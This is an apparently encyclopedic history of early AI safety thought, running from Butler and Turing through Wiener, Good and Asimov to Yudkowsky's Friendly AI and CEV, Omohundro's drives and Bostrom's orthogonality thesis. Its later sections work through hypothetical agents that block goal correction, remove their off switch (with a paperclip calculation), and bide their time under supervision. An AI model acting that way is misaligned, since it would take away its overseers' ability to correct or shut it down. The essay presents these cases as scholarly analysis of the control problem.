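# The early research agenda of AI safety: friendly AI, confinement and the control problem, and what became of them

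## Ideas about controlling machines before 2000

The control problem is the question of how people can make sure that a machine more capable than they are does what they intend. Between 2000 and about 2015, a small group of writers and academics turned this worry into a list of research problems. They included the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Researchers now call most of this work AI safety or alignment. Alignment means that an AI system's behaviour and goals match what its designers or users intend. The early writers had no very capable machine to study, so they reasoned from a few abstract concepts and from warnings that others had issued on and off since 1863.

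### The basic concepts

The AI programs of 2000 each did one kind of task, such as playing chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI. Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (quoted in Burden, 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*), and he deliberately left open how anyone would build one.

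To reason about machines that did not exist yet, the early writers took a model of how an agent chooses from decision theory. In this model, a utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. When an agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies each possible outcome's number by that outcome's probability and adds the results to get the action's expected utility. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

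Much of the early literature is about things that people care about but forgot to include in a machine's utility function. Suppose a delivery robot's utility is the number of parcels it delivers by noon. The main road offers a 90 per cent chance of delivering 10 parcels and a 10 per cent chance of a jam and no deliveries, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. A short cut offers an even chance of delivering 20 parcels or 2, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 2 = 11, and the robot takes it. If the short cut runs through somebody's vegetable garden, the robot still takes it, because its utility counts only parcels. If the designer had subtracted 5 for a ruined garden, the short cut's expected utility would have been 6, and the robot would have kept to the main road.

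Advanced machines might not behave like this. Reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error from a reward signal, typically learn to maximise expected reward. But Burden points out that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously maximise a utility function, so human-level intelligence cannot require it. He leaves open whether superintelligence does. Arguments about ideal maximisers may therefore not apply to other kinds of machine.

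### Butler and Turing

In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, later the author of the satirical novel *Erewhon*. He described machinery as a new kingdom of life that evolved through selection for usefulness to people, as animals evolve through natural selection. The watch had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive them extinct. Butler argued that people were breeding their own successors by giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would be to machines what intellect is to humans. He expected machines to treat humans kindly, much as humans treat horses and dogs, because machines could not reproduce without human help. He nevertheless called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if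 this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

It is unclear how much of this Butler meant. Two years later, in a second letter to the same newspaper, he described machines as extensions of the human body and a help to human evolution. The first letter's only safeguard was that machines need people in order to multiply. This was true of the machines of his day, but Butler allowed that it might stop being true.

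Alan Turing gave two talks about thinking machines on BBC radio in 1951. In "Can Digital Computers Think?", he considered keeping such machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that even then we would feel humbled as a species. He thought the danger would come within the next thousand years, if it came at all. He gave the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), for a discussion programme produced in Manchester. In it, he supposed that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip us. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

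Turing's remarks sound like warnings, and later writers have used them that way. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky founded in 2000, posted a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, under the username lukeprog (2012). His extract from the second talk includes Turing's predictions that machines would outstrip people and take control. It leaves out the sentences just before, in which Turing makes fun of intellectuals afraid for their jobs, and the reference to Butler just after. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, takes the jokes into account and reads the broadcasts as serious satire of learned men who used their standing to keep power. On his account, Turing believed that the machines were possible and hoped that they would spread power more widely. If Gonçalves is right, the broadcasts are weak evidence that Turing was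 alarmed, though either way he did forecast that machines would quickly overtake people.

### Wiener on the purpose put into the machine

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and correct it. His counter-example was a program that learned to play checkers. It scored each possible move by weighting factors such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time it stopped playing and reviewed its past games to find the weights that would have corresponded best to winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could beat the people who had written them. The programmer had chosen the factors but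 could not foresee the tactics or even the detailed strategy.

Most of the rest of the article is about time. Wiener granted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but they may do so only after it has finished its task. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about his body's position. Similarly, an off switch may work perfectly while nobody knows when to use it. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output can go bankrupt making unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

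Wiener also gave examples in which the goal itself is at fault. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after a factory machine kills his son. A computer meant to direct a push-button war would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the computer may win by those rules in a way that destroys the country. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine too fast to interfere with had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

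The disaster Wiener described requires both a wrong purpose and nobody able to intervene in time. The delivery robot in the vegetable garden has a wrong purpose, but an owner who is watching can stop it. Wiener thought intervention would get harder as machines improved, and he compared the problem to slavery. The slaveholder wants a slave who is both clever and obedient, but, Wiener wrote, "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". This is a much larger claim than the one about speed, and his only support for it was the example of the clever Greek slave who must often have managed his duller Roman master. He also had no method for getting the purpose right. He asked people to use their imagination to the full before they used the machines.

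Wiener's work resembles later alignment research, but it is doubtful that the field descends directly from it. lukeprog's timeline does not list him. In *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk was a regular subject, a reader is struck by how much the article overlaps with the forum's own discussions. The reader treats the article as a discovery rather than a founding text.

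### Good and the intelligence explosion

The British statistician Irving John Good clearly influenced the early AI safety agenda. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with his conjecture and says their institute aims to prevent a catastrophe arising from what he described.

Good worked the idea out over several years. In a 1959 passage that lukeprog reproduces, he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Good (1962) guessed that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one equal to a human baby for many times the money, and one equal to a baby Newton for a small percentage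 more. They could then educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine.

The version that everybody quotes comes from Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965. It takes three steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
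2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and there would follow an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

By Good's definition, a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines. The definition does not establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, and later critics challenged the argument on this point. Under Good's condition, people would learn how to control the machine by asking it, but they would already need enough control to get an honest answer. He did not dwell on this problem. Most of the paper concerns meaning, recall and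 theories of how groups of brain cells work together, and Good says in its opening sentence that human survival depends on building the machine early.

Good had grown more cautious by 1970, when he argued, again in lukeprog's extracts, that being ready to cut the power would not be enough, because a machine that gave advice could influence who stood at the switch. People would have to watch its "motivation", as they do with politicians. He proposed an association to study the matter and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. In 1982 he was considering how to design an ethical machine when philosophers had not settled ethics in 2,500 years. He did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and asking it to solve the philosophical problems. This approach has the same difficulty as the docile machine of the 1960s.

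### From Asimov's laws to checkable agents

The most famous rules for safe machines, Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, were introduced in his short story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. The story is about the laws going wrong. Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines* describes how people send the robot Speedy to fetch selenium from a place with dangerous gas. He retreats to protect himself, then turns back to obey the order when the threat recedes, and keeps circling until his keepers risk their own lives, which brings the first law into play.

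*Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), published over two issues of the magazine *IEEE Computer*, examined the laws' implications for information technology. Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, treated the first law as a technical problem in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*. They asked how to formalise "harm", how an agent can avoid harmful actions without an impossible amount of computation, how it should resolve conflicts between its task and avoiding harm, and when it should stop a person from harming herself.

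A program told to free space on a disk shows why the questions are hard. Deleting a temporary file is harmless and deleting the only copy of a thesis is not, but the program treats both as files. It would be useless if it asked about every file, and it would never finish if it tried to trace every consequence of every deletion. Weld and Etzioni treated some of their questions in technical detail, but their main purpose was to get colleagues to pay attention. They warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was some credible way of making them safe. They were worried about public trust in ordinary software and robots, not about Good's intelligence explosion. Seven years later, *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) responded to their call.

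Diana Gordon, a computer scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, worked on another problem, which was that a program can change through learning after someone has checked it. In "Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers" (1998) and the longer "Asimovian Adaptive Agents" (2000), she gave each agent a plan in the form of a finite-state automaton, which is a map of the situations the agent can be in and the moves between them. A verification program proves that the plan has a required property, such as never taking a certain action in a certain state. When the agent learns, its plan changes and the proof no longer applies, but rechecking everything after each change is slow. Gordon proved that certain kinds of change can never break certain kinds of property, so the agent can skip the check in those cases, and she devised faster ways to recheck the plan after other changes.

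This was an early solution, for small agents, to the problem of how a machine can change itself and stay safe, which Yudkowsky would soon pose for very large agents. It works only if the plan is small enough to verify and someone can state the required property in logic. Nobody can yet do this for "do no harm", so the first of Weld and Etzioni's questions remains open.

### Vinge, and the position in 2000

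Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, brought Good's conjecture to a wider public. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity", a point beyond which accelerating technology would make human affairs unrecognisable. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) kept the word but tied it to the creation of superhuman intellect. Without that, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches. He wrote that human extinction could result if people could neither prevent the singularity nor confine it, and he did not believe that confinement would work.

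The roboticist Hans Moravec agreed in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but he still wanted to build them. He argued that a deadly virus or an asteroid would arrive sooner or later, and that a more competent culture would stand a better chance against it. According to pedrochaves's *History of AI Risk Thought*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had worried in 1984 that machines might not do what we want because we are bad at expressing what we want, a point Wiener had made a generation earlier.

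Burden calls most of the thinking before 2000 extremely speculative. That describes Good and Vinge well, but it is less fair to Wiener, who argued from an existing program, and it does not fit Gordon, who proved results about small agents. The people who wrote about superhuman machines had no proofs.

Good's date of 1980 passed without the discussion he had asked for. In 2000 the subject still had no journal and no agreed list of problems. The closest thing it had to a meeting place was the extropians mailing list, which enthusiasts for overcoming human limits through technology had started in 1991. Its members argued over many of the ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later published, and at first they agreed to keep the discussions private. The subject's first institution, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was founded in July 2000, initially to build a superintelligent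 machine.

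## Friendly AI: the Singularity Institute's first programme, 2000 to 2004

The Singularity Institute set out to build an advanced AI, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had not always thought that making one safe was a separate task. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) recalled that a mistake he made at sixteen about how morality works had led him to think he need only build a powerful self-improving machine and "wave it cheerily on its way". He did not admit that there was a problem until he was twenty. He was born in September 1979, so this was between late 1999 and late 2000, at about the time the institute opened.

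By May 2001 the institute was calling the kind of AI it wanted a "Friendly AI". *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction, defines this as an AI that takes actions that are "on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity". The institute still meant to build one, and soon. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) opposed both regulating AI research and giving it up. He argued that delay would favour careless developers, because faster computers would let less and less skilled people build an AI but would not make Friendliness any easier.

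The institute later stopped trying to build or hasten advanced AI and worked only on safety, though Burden says it is not clear exactly when. The change probably came after the 2004 paper, which still describes a team of programmers who would one day start a superintelligence.

### Why neither rules nor human feelings would do

*Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length document, uses a method drawn from bridge-building. A cautious forecaster of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy lorries. Yudkowsky took the engineer's approach. He assumed that an AI would go from modest beginnings to superintelligence in weeks or hours, that it would command technology far beyond ours, and that nobody would be able to shut it down. He also thought this was the most likely outcome. On these assumptions, any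 method that relied on the AI being weak or believing something false would eventually fail. He also assumed that nobody could contain the AI by force, a view he tried to demonstrate in 2002 with his AI-box experiments.

Laws like Asimov's work badly under these assumptions, because an AI that understands its own program and can rewrite it will keep a rule only if its goals give it a reason to. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," Yudkowsky wrote, and layers of prohibitions only guard against what happens afterwards. No one can word a rule well enough, either. In an example Yudkowsky took from Terry Pratchett's novel *Feet of Clay*, a golem polishes the dishes until they are as thin as paper because it does not understand the order, unlike the djinn in old stories, who twists a wish out of spite. People who decide to cross the street do not pave it over by mistake,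 because they know what they are trying to do. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to understand its goals this way, without needing an ever longer list of exceptions.

He was just as suspicious of giving the machine human motives, or of expecting it to have them. Humans resent their masters, favour themselves and seek revenge because those traits helped their ancestors to survive and breed. A designed mind would have none of them unless somebody put them in. An AI whose Friendliness failed might well exterminate humanity, but it would not justify doing so by claiming that humans were obsolete. Kindness and common sense are also products of human evolution, so a designed mind would lack those too unless somebody put them in. He advised against using artificial evolution to breed AIs because it might make them selfish.

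Friendly AI depends on programmers who design a mind's goals deliberately and can see what they have designed. Yudkowsky knew that other people might have more money and computing power and use evolution instead, and he mostly advised them against it.

### Goals that the machine can doubt

Programmers make mistakes, so a Friendly AI has to let them correct its goals. Yudkowsky showed why an ordinary goal-seeking machine would not. Suppose that an AI has three final goals and its programmers want to delete the third. The AI forecasts what happens in each case:

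1. If it stops them, its future self will pursue all three goals, and the future will fulfil three out of three of its present goals.
2. If it lets them, its future self will pursue two goals, and the future will fulfil two out of three.

It judges both futures by the goals it has now, so it stops them.

The difficulty does not arise for a goal that is only a means to something else. A man who carries an umbrella to stay dry will happily leave it at home once he hears that the rain has stopped. Yudkowsky wanted to make final goals behave more like this. The AI would treat its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself that the programmers knew more about, and would treat what they said as evidence.

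He worked through an example. The AI thinks that there is a 90 per cent chance that some action is Friendly. If it is, the programmers will say so 80 per cent of the time and will almost never call it unFriendly. If it is not, they will object 90 per cent of the time and approve by mistake 1 per cent of the time. When the AI hears "this is Friendly", the probability that the action really is Friendly becomes

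(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.9986.

A single objection from a programmer raises the probability that the action is unFriendly from 10 per cent to 99.9 per cent. If the programmers stay silent, the probability that it is Friendly rises only from 90 per cent to about 95 per cent.

Doubt also gives the AI a reason to leave the programmers in charge of its goals. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of matching the AI's current description of Friendliness, and that description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the plan has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent chance of being Friendly. An AI that prevented the programmers from correcting it would lose its best means of improving the description. Later researchers called this readiness to accept correction corrigibility.

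Yudkowsky knew that attaching probabilities to goals was not enough, because an AI might simply pursue the events that raise or lower a "probability". He imagined a programmer telling an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI proposing to turn the universe into copies of them. The programmer changes its real goal to his satisfaction with its goals, and it offers to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction. In the next version, the AI treats his words as evidence of what a sane programmer would want. It accepts his correction, but by then it has already transformed the Midwest. It asks before acting only after further training.

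The AI's trust in the programmers is also circular, because they told it that they know about Friendliness. Yudkowsky called this circularity real but not fatal. If the AI caught them in a serious lie, however, it might reject nearly everything they had taught it. He wanted the AI to learn the programmers' moral judgements and the reasons behind them. If a programmer reached a conclusion from a sound principle and a false belief, the AI could keep the principle, correct the belief and reach a better conclusion. In the ideal case, any competent team would end up with the same Friendly AI, whatever the team's opinions. That requires human moral reasoning to converge once its errors are corrected. Yudkowsky gave reasons to hope that it would, but did not show that it would.

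Yudkowsky did not stand by the document for long. Burden reports that Yudkowsky regards most of his own work from before 2002 as obsolete. In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that his younger self had not got the theory right, "not even close", and mocked the names he had invented for ideas that already had standard names. In 2001 he had sketched a world in which a superintelligence makes it impossible to kill, harm or alter anybody without their permission. By 2004 he was no longer sure that people should never affect each other without consent, because he thought ruling this out would destroy much of human nature. He kept the idea of a machine whose goals remain open to correction.

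### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Creating Friendly AI* (2001) is mostly about how an AI could learn and keep good goals, while *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is about what those goals should be. Yudkowsky begins the 2004 paper with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A does not help him. Yudkowsky treats what Fred would choose if he knew the facts as part of his volition, and calls working it out extrapolation. For humanity as a whole, a machine would have to estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together, and then act where those wishes agreed.

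He named three problems that could arise in the extrapolation. Spread means that it could come out in several ways. Muddle means that a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Tomas, disagree about a marsh. Ana wants the village to spray it with insecticide because its mosquitoes give her children malaria. Tomas fishes there and wants to ban spraying because the insecticide would kill the fish. Neither knows that a certain bacterium kills mosquito larvae but doesn't harm fish. If they knew, both would choose it, so their volitions cohere on this point even though their stated wishes conflict. The distance is short because they would need to learn only one fact to agree.

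Ana would also like to drain the marsh and build houses, while Tomas wants it left wild. Part of her reason is a grudge against Tomas, and she wishes she did not bear grudges. Without the grudge she would still want the houses, but less. Tomas would want the marsh wild however much he learned. A machine following Yudkowsky's proposal would bring in the bacterium and leave the two of them to argue about the drainage.

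Among billions of people, coherence grows with the number who agree and with how strongly and clearly they do so, and it shrinks when others clearly disagree. A mild, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear one of 10 per cent. The machine should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, which would help Tomas. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the machine should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

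Yudkowsky changed his mind about some of this within two days and left both versions in the paper. He had come to see the scheme as only a first step, meant to find out what arrangement people would want to replace it. If the first step forced everyone to compromise, they might never be able to get rid of the compromise. Similarly, he would not begin by giving each person a separate wish, because a collective process could decide to become an individual one but not the other way round.

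He admitted that the result might be horrible. Perhaps 80 per cent of people would still be selfish when fully informed, and would vote to take away the other 20 per cent's say. He would not add a bill of rights to prevent this, because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong, and because the programmers would then be ruling everyone else. He allowed at most a "Last Judge", a person who would approve or reject the predicted outcome. This safeguard is awkward because, as he pointed out, Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, so a judge from our own time might reject a good future.

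"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" did not give enough detail for anyone to build the system, and Yudkowsky said that it set out what he wanted, not how to do it. He described the central step, getting from knowledge of the brain of Fred, a hypothetical person, to Fred's volition, as "something complicated". Burden notes that Yudkowsky did not say how much agreement counts as coherence. It was also possible that a model detailed enough to predict a person's considered wishes would itself be a person, and Yudkowsky asked readers to raise that problem again in a year. He thought that arguing about what the machine would decide was a waste of time, and announced that he would charge people $10 to do so for 48 hours on his mailing list.

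Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is better as an argument about method. Tarleton (2010), in a report with the same title, presented the proposal as an alternative to programming a particular moral theory. Developers would instead build a system that discovers what goals we would want on reflection. Yudkowsky preferred this because people have hundreds of drives, and a list of ten principles leaves out nearly all of them. To support the approach, he imagined terrorists who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear getting it wrong. Most of us would advise them not to trust their present opinions, and he thought he should take the same advice.

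### Hibbard's machines that value happiness

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a design that was much easier to imagine building. In "Super-intelligent machines", a 2001 magazine column, he suggested that engineers first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then use this recognition to reward more powerful machines, which would learn to do what made people happy.

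Yudkowsky criticized this kind of plan in 2004 without naming Hibbard. He wrote that an AI rewarded with pictures of smiling humans would fill the solar system with microscopic smiley faces rather than keep everyone happy whether they liked it or not. The training examples do not determine what the AI will count as a smile in situations unlike them, and a tiny picture is much easier to make than a happy person.

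He later raised the objection against Hibbard's column by name in a draft book chapter. He compared the plan to a well-known story about a neural network that seemed to have learned to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs, but had actually learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He could not find a first-hand report that this had ever happened.

Hibbard replied that the comparison did not apply to reinforcement learning in general, because a reinforcement learner can keep receiving corrections after its first training and the tank detector could not. He also said that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a recogniser of human expressions that was better than our own eyes and that tiny pictures would not fool. He had already replaced the 2001 plan in 2004 with a two-layer system, in which people's expressions of agreement would train the machine to recognise happiness,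 and the happiness it recognised would reward its actions.

Hibbard was right that the smiley-face outcome depends on a poor recogniser, but a machine that recognises happiness perfectly could still make people happy by altering them. Yudkowsky's own 2001 document describes such a case, in which an AI offers to rewire its programmer's brain. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) relays a similar warning, that a machine built to satisfy human preferences might give people preferences that are easier to satisfy. The second layer has the same weakness, since a powerful machine could also change what people agree to.

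Sotala and Yampolskiy list a 2005 critique in which Hibbard, in turn, criticized the institute's theory of "collective volition", as Yudkowsky was calling the proposal in his mailing-list messages. They also list a 2012 note, "The error in my 2001 VisFiles column", in which Hibbard acknowledged a mistake. By then he was working on formal designs in which an agent's utility depends on its model of the world.

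### Goertzel's doubts about guarantees

Ben Goertzel, who was building AI systems himself, was at first an admirer. In praise printed at the front of *Creating Friendly AI*, he called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. In 2006 he published an essay on how, according to its title, "the complexity of the world" limits AI friendliness.

He was objecting to the hope that someone might prove in advance that an AI would be Friendly. In later writing he argued that such a proof would probably need great advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also need a formal definition of Friendliness, and philosophers have never formalised human morality. If the proof depended on the AI's surroundings, somebody would have to formalise those too, although the world is enormously complicated and physics is incomplete. In 2010 he also proposed "coherent aggregated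 volition" as a substitute for Yudkowsky's proposal. It would combine the values people actually have, without extrapolating them.

The institute later conceded part of this. It gave up on guaranteeing outcomes and hoped to guarantee only what the AI would be trying to do. This is a reasonable distinction. Nobody can tell from a chess program's code that it will beat the world champion, but an expert may be able to tell that it is looking for winning moves. The concession addresses Goertzel's point about the complexity of the world but not his point about morality, because Friendliness, unlike winning at chess, had no exact definition.

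## Why most goals were thought dangerous: drives and orthogonality, 2003 to 2012

It would matter less that nobody could define Friendliness if a machine with some other goal were harmless. Between 2003 and 2012 Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that such a machine would usually be dangerous. They supplied the parts of the argument at different times, but it has four premises:

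1. A machine can be extremely intelligent and have almost any final goal. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis.
2. Almost any final goal gives a machine reason to keep running, keep its goal, improve itself and acquire resources. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis.
3. A superintelligence could do these things even if people tried to stop it.
4. People need the same resources, and may want to change the machine or switch it off.

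If all four are true, a superintelligence is a threat unless its goal includes looking after people.

### The paperclip factory

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists every attempt to change this goal, and it turns first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It has this goal because a well-meaning team of programmers made a mistake when they designed it. The machine has no malice toward people, but, as Yudkowsky later put it to the economist Bryan Caplan, they consist of atoms that it could use for paperclips.

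In the 2003 paper, Bostrom also made an early version of the argument that machines will keep their goals, but he saw this as good news. He reasoned that a superintelligence that starts with a friendly top goal will not deliberately get rid of it, just as a true friend would not try to become someone who wants to hurt you. The same stability makes a mistake permanent if the top goal is to make paperclips. Bostrom therefore recommended giving the machine an explicit top goal. He also recommended building it as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology.

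Yudkowsky (2006) argued that a machine's ability to do something does not mean it would do it. The draft chapter, which also criticized Hibbard, came out as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) in a book that Bostrom co-edited. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but the future would be full of them only if the machine also had the goal of baking them. Yudkowsky found the same mistake in the argument that we should not build AI because it could wipe out humanity, and in the argument that we should build it because it could cure diseases.

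As in 2001, he warned against expecting a machine to have human motives. Human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, and two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. He therefore told his readers not to make claims about what all AIs will want, but to try to design one particular AI whose good effects they could establish in advance.

### Omohundro's drives

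Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, which he defined as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". If he was right, these drives would supply Yudkowsky's missing motive, because a machine can want things that lead to harm without wanting to harm anybody.

Omohundro's example was a robot that plays chess. In a ten-minute conference talk in March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess. He assumed only that the robot takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and said it made no difference whether engineers built it from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

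Omohundro's argument begins with self-improvement. If the robot finds a better way to learn chess, it will play better for the rest of its existence, so a single change can benefit it many times. A bad change can do lasting damage, so the robot has reason to study itself closely before it alters anything and to work out exactly what its goals are. He thought forbidding self-improvement was hopeless, because a capable system would treat the ban as another obstacle to its goal.

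A self-improving system would also try to make its preferences consistent. Omohundro imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. If each trip costs $50, this traveller can spend $150 on three trips that each seem an improvement and end up back at the start. According to a theorem in economics, an agent can avoid all such losses only if it behaves as though it were maximising expected utility. Competition and natural selection create pressure to fix only the inconsistencies that somebody is exploiting at the time, but Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for all of them and remove those it could fix without using too many resources.

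The usual illustration of why an agent would keep its goals is Gandhi and the murder pill. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he can see that he would then kill people, which is terrible by his present values. Yudkowsky's draft chapter has the same example in the first person, and by October 2010 Gandhi was in the title of a LessWrong post, erratio's *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness* (2010). The same reasoning holds whatever the agent's goals, so a contented murderer would refuse a pill that made him gentle, and a paperclip maximiser would refuse to become a Friendly AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky had tried to solve this resistance to changing goals by making an AI doubt its own description of its goals.

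Omohundro knew of three exceptions. Someone could give a machine a utility function that refers to its own contents, so that the machine does best by changing them. A machine short of memory might delete a part of its utility function that it never expected to use. In the third case, which Omohundro credited to Carl Shulman, a machine might deter attackers by giving itself a real desire for revenge and letting them see it.

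Resources are useful for almost any goal. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later piece on Omohundro's website, points out that a chess robot needs computing power and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. Its goal gives it no reason to care whose money it uses, just as the delivery robot's goal gave it no reason to care about the vegetable garden. But because resources are so widely useful, a robot with almost any goal has a reason to take what belongs to others.

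### The off switch

Self-preservation was the drive that caused the most argument. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argued that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play while it is off. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this, but that some adults at his lectures stood up red in the face and shouted.

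A calculation shows how the reason arises and how strong it is. Suppose an agent makes 100 paperclips a day and could run for 1,000 days, but there is a 0.2 chance that its owners will switch it off after day 100. If it leaves the switch alone, it expects to make

0.8 × 100,000 + 0.2 × 10,000 = 82,000 paperclips.

If it spends its first day removing the switch, it loses that day's output and makes 999 × 100 = 99,900 paperclips. It gains 17,900 paperclips on average, although its utility function has no term for survival. Even a small risk of a switch-off is enough. If the probability is p, leaving the switch alone yields 100,000 − 90,000p paperclips on average, so removing it is better whenever p is above about 0.0011, or roughly one in 900.

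An agent that counts only today's output has no such reason. Each day it can make 100 paperclips by working or none by removing the switch, so it works. Merely valuing later output less would not have this effect. Suppose an agent values each day's paperclips 5 per cent less than those of the day before. On day 1, removing the switch would mean giving up 100 paperclips for a distant benefit now worth only about 2. But on day 100 the benefit starts the next morning and is worth 380, so the agent removes the switch.

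The owners might also notice the attempt on the first day and shut the agent down at once. If the probability of this is q, the agent expects (1 − q) × 99,900 paperclips from trying, which is less than 82,000 if q is above about 0.18. With good enough supervision, an agent that would otherwise remove its switch will leave it alone, and its owners cannot tell from this behaviour whether it accepts being switched off or is waiting for a better chance.

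### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) turned these ideas into two general theses. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, for example, and nobody says they have a drive to do it. He used the term "instrumental goals" instead, for goals that an agent has because they help with its final goal.

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a mind at almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A planner can use this skill to cure malaria or to count the grains of sand on a beach. He allowed for some exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and strongly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent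 for long.

In 2012 Bostrom answered an obvious objection to the orthogonality thesis, that a superintelligent machine would realise that paperclips are not worth so much trouble. He had himself written in 2003 that a superintelligence could surpass people at moral thinking, in so far as moral questions have answers that can be found by reasoning. His reply began with David Hume's view that beliefs do not move anyone to act without a desire. On that view, a machine could know everything about morality and not care. But Bostrom did not want the thesis to depend on Hume. Even if anyone who fully understood morality had to act on it, he argued, a machine might be superb at planning and lack whatever that understanding requires.

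He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to distinguish intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. A man cares about his future pains normally, except for any that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man may still be excellent at planning.

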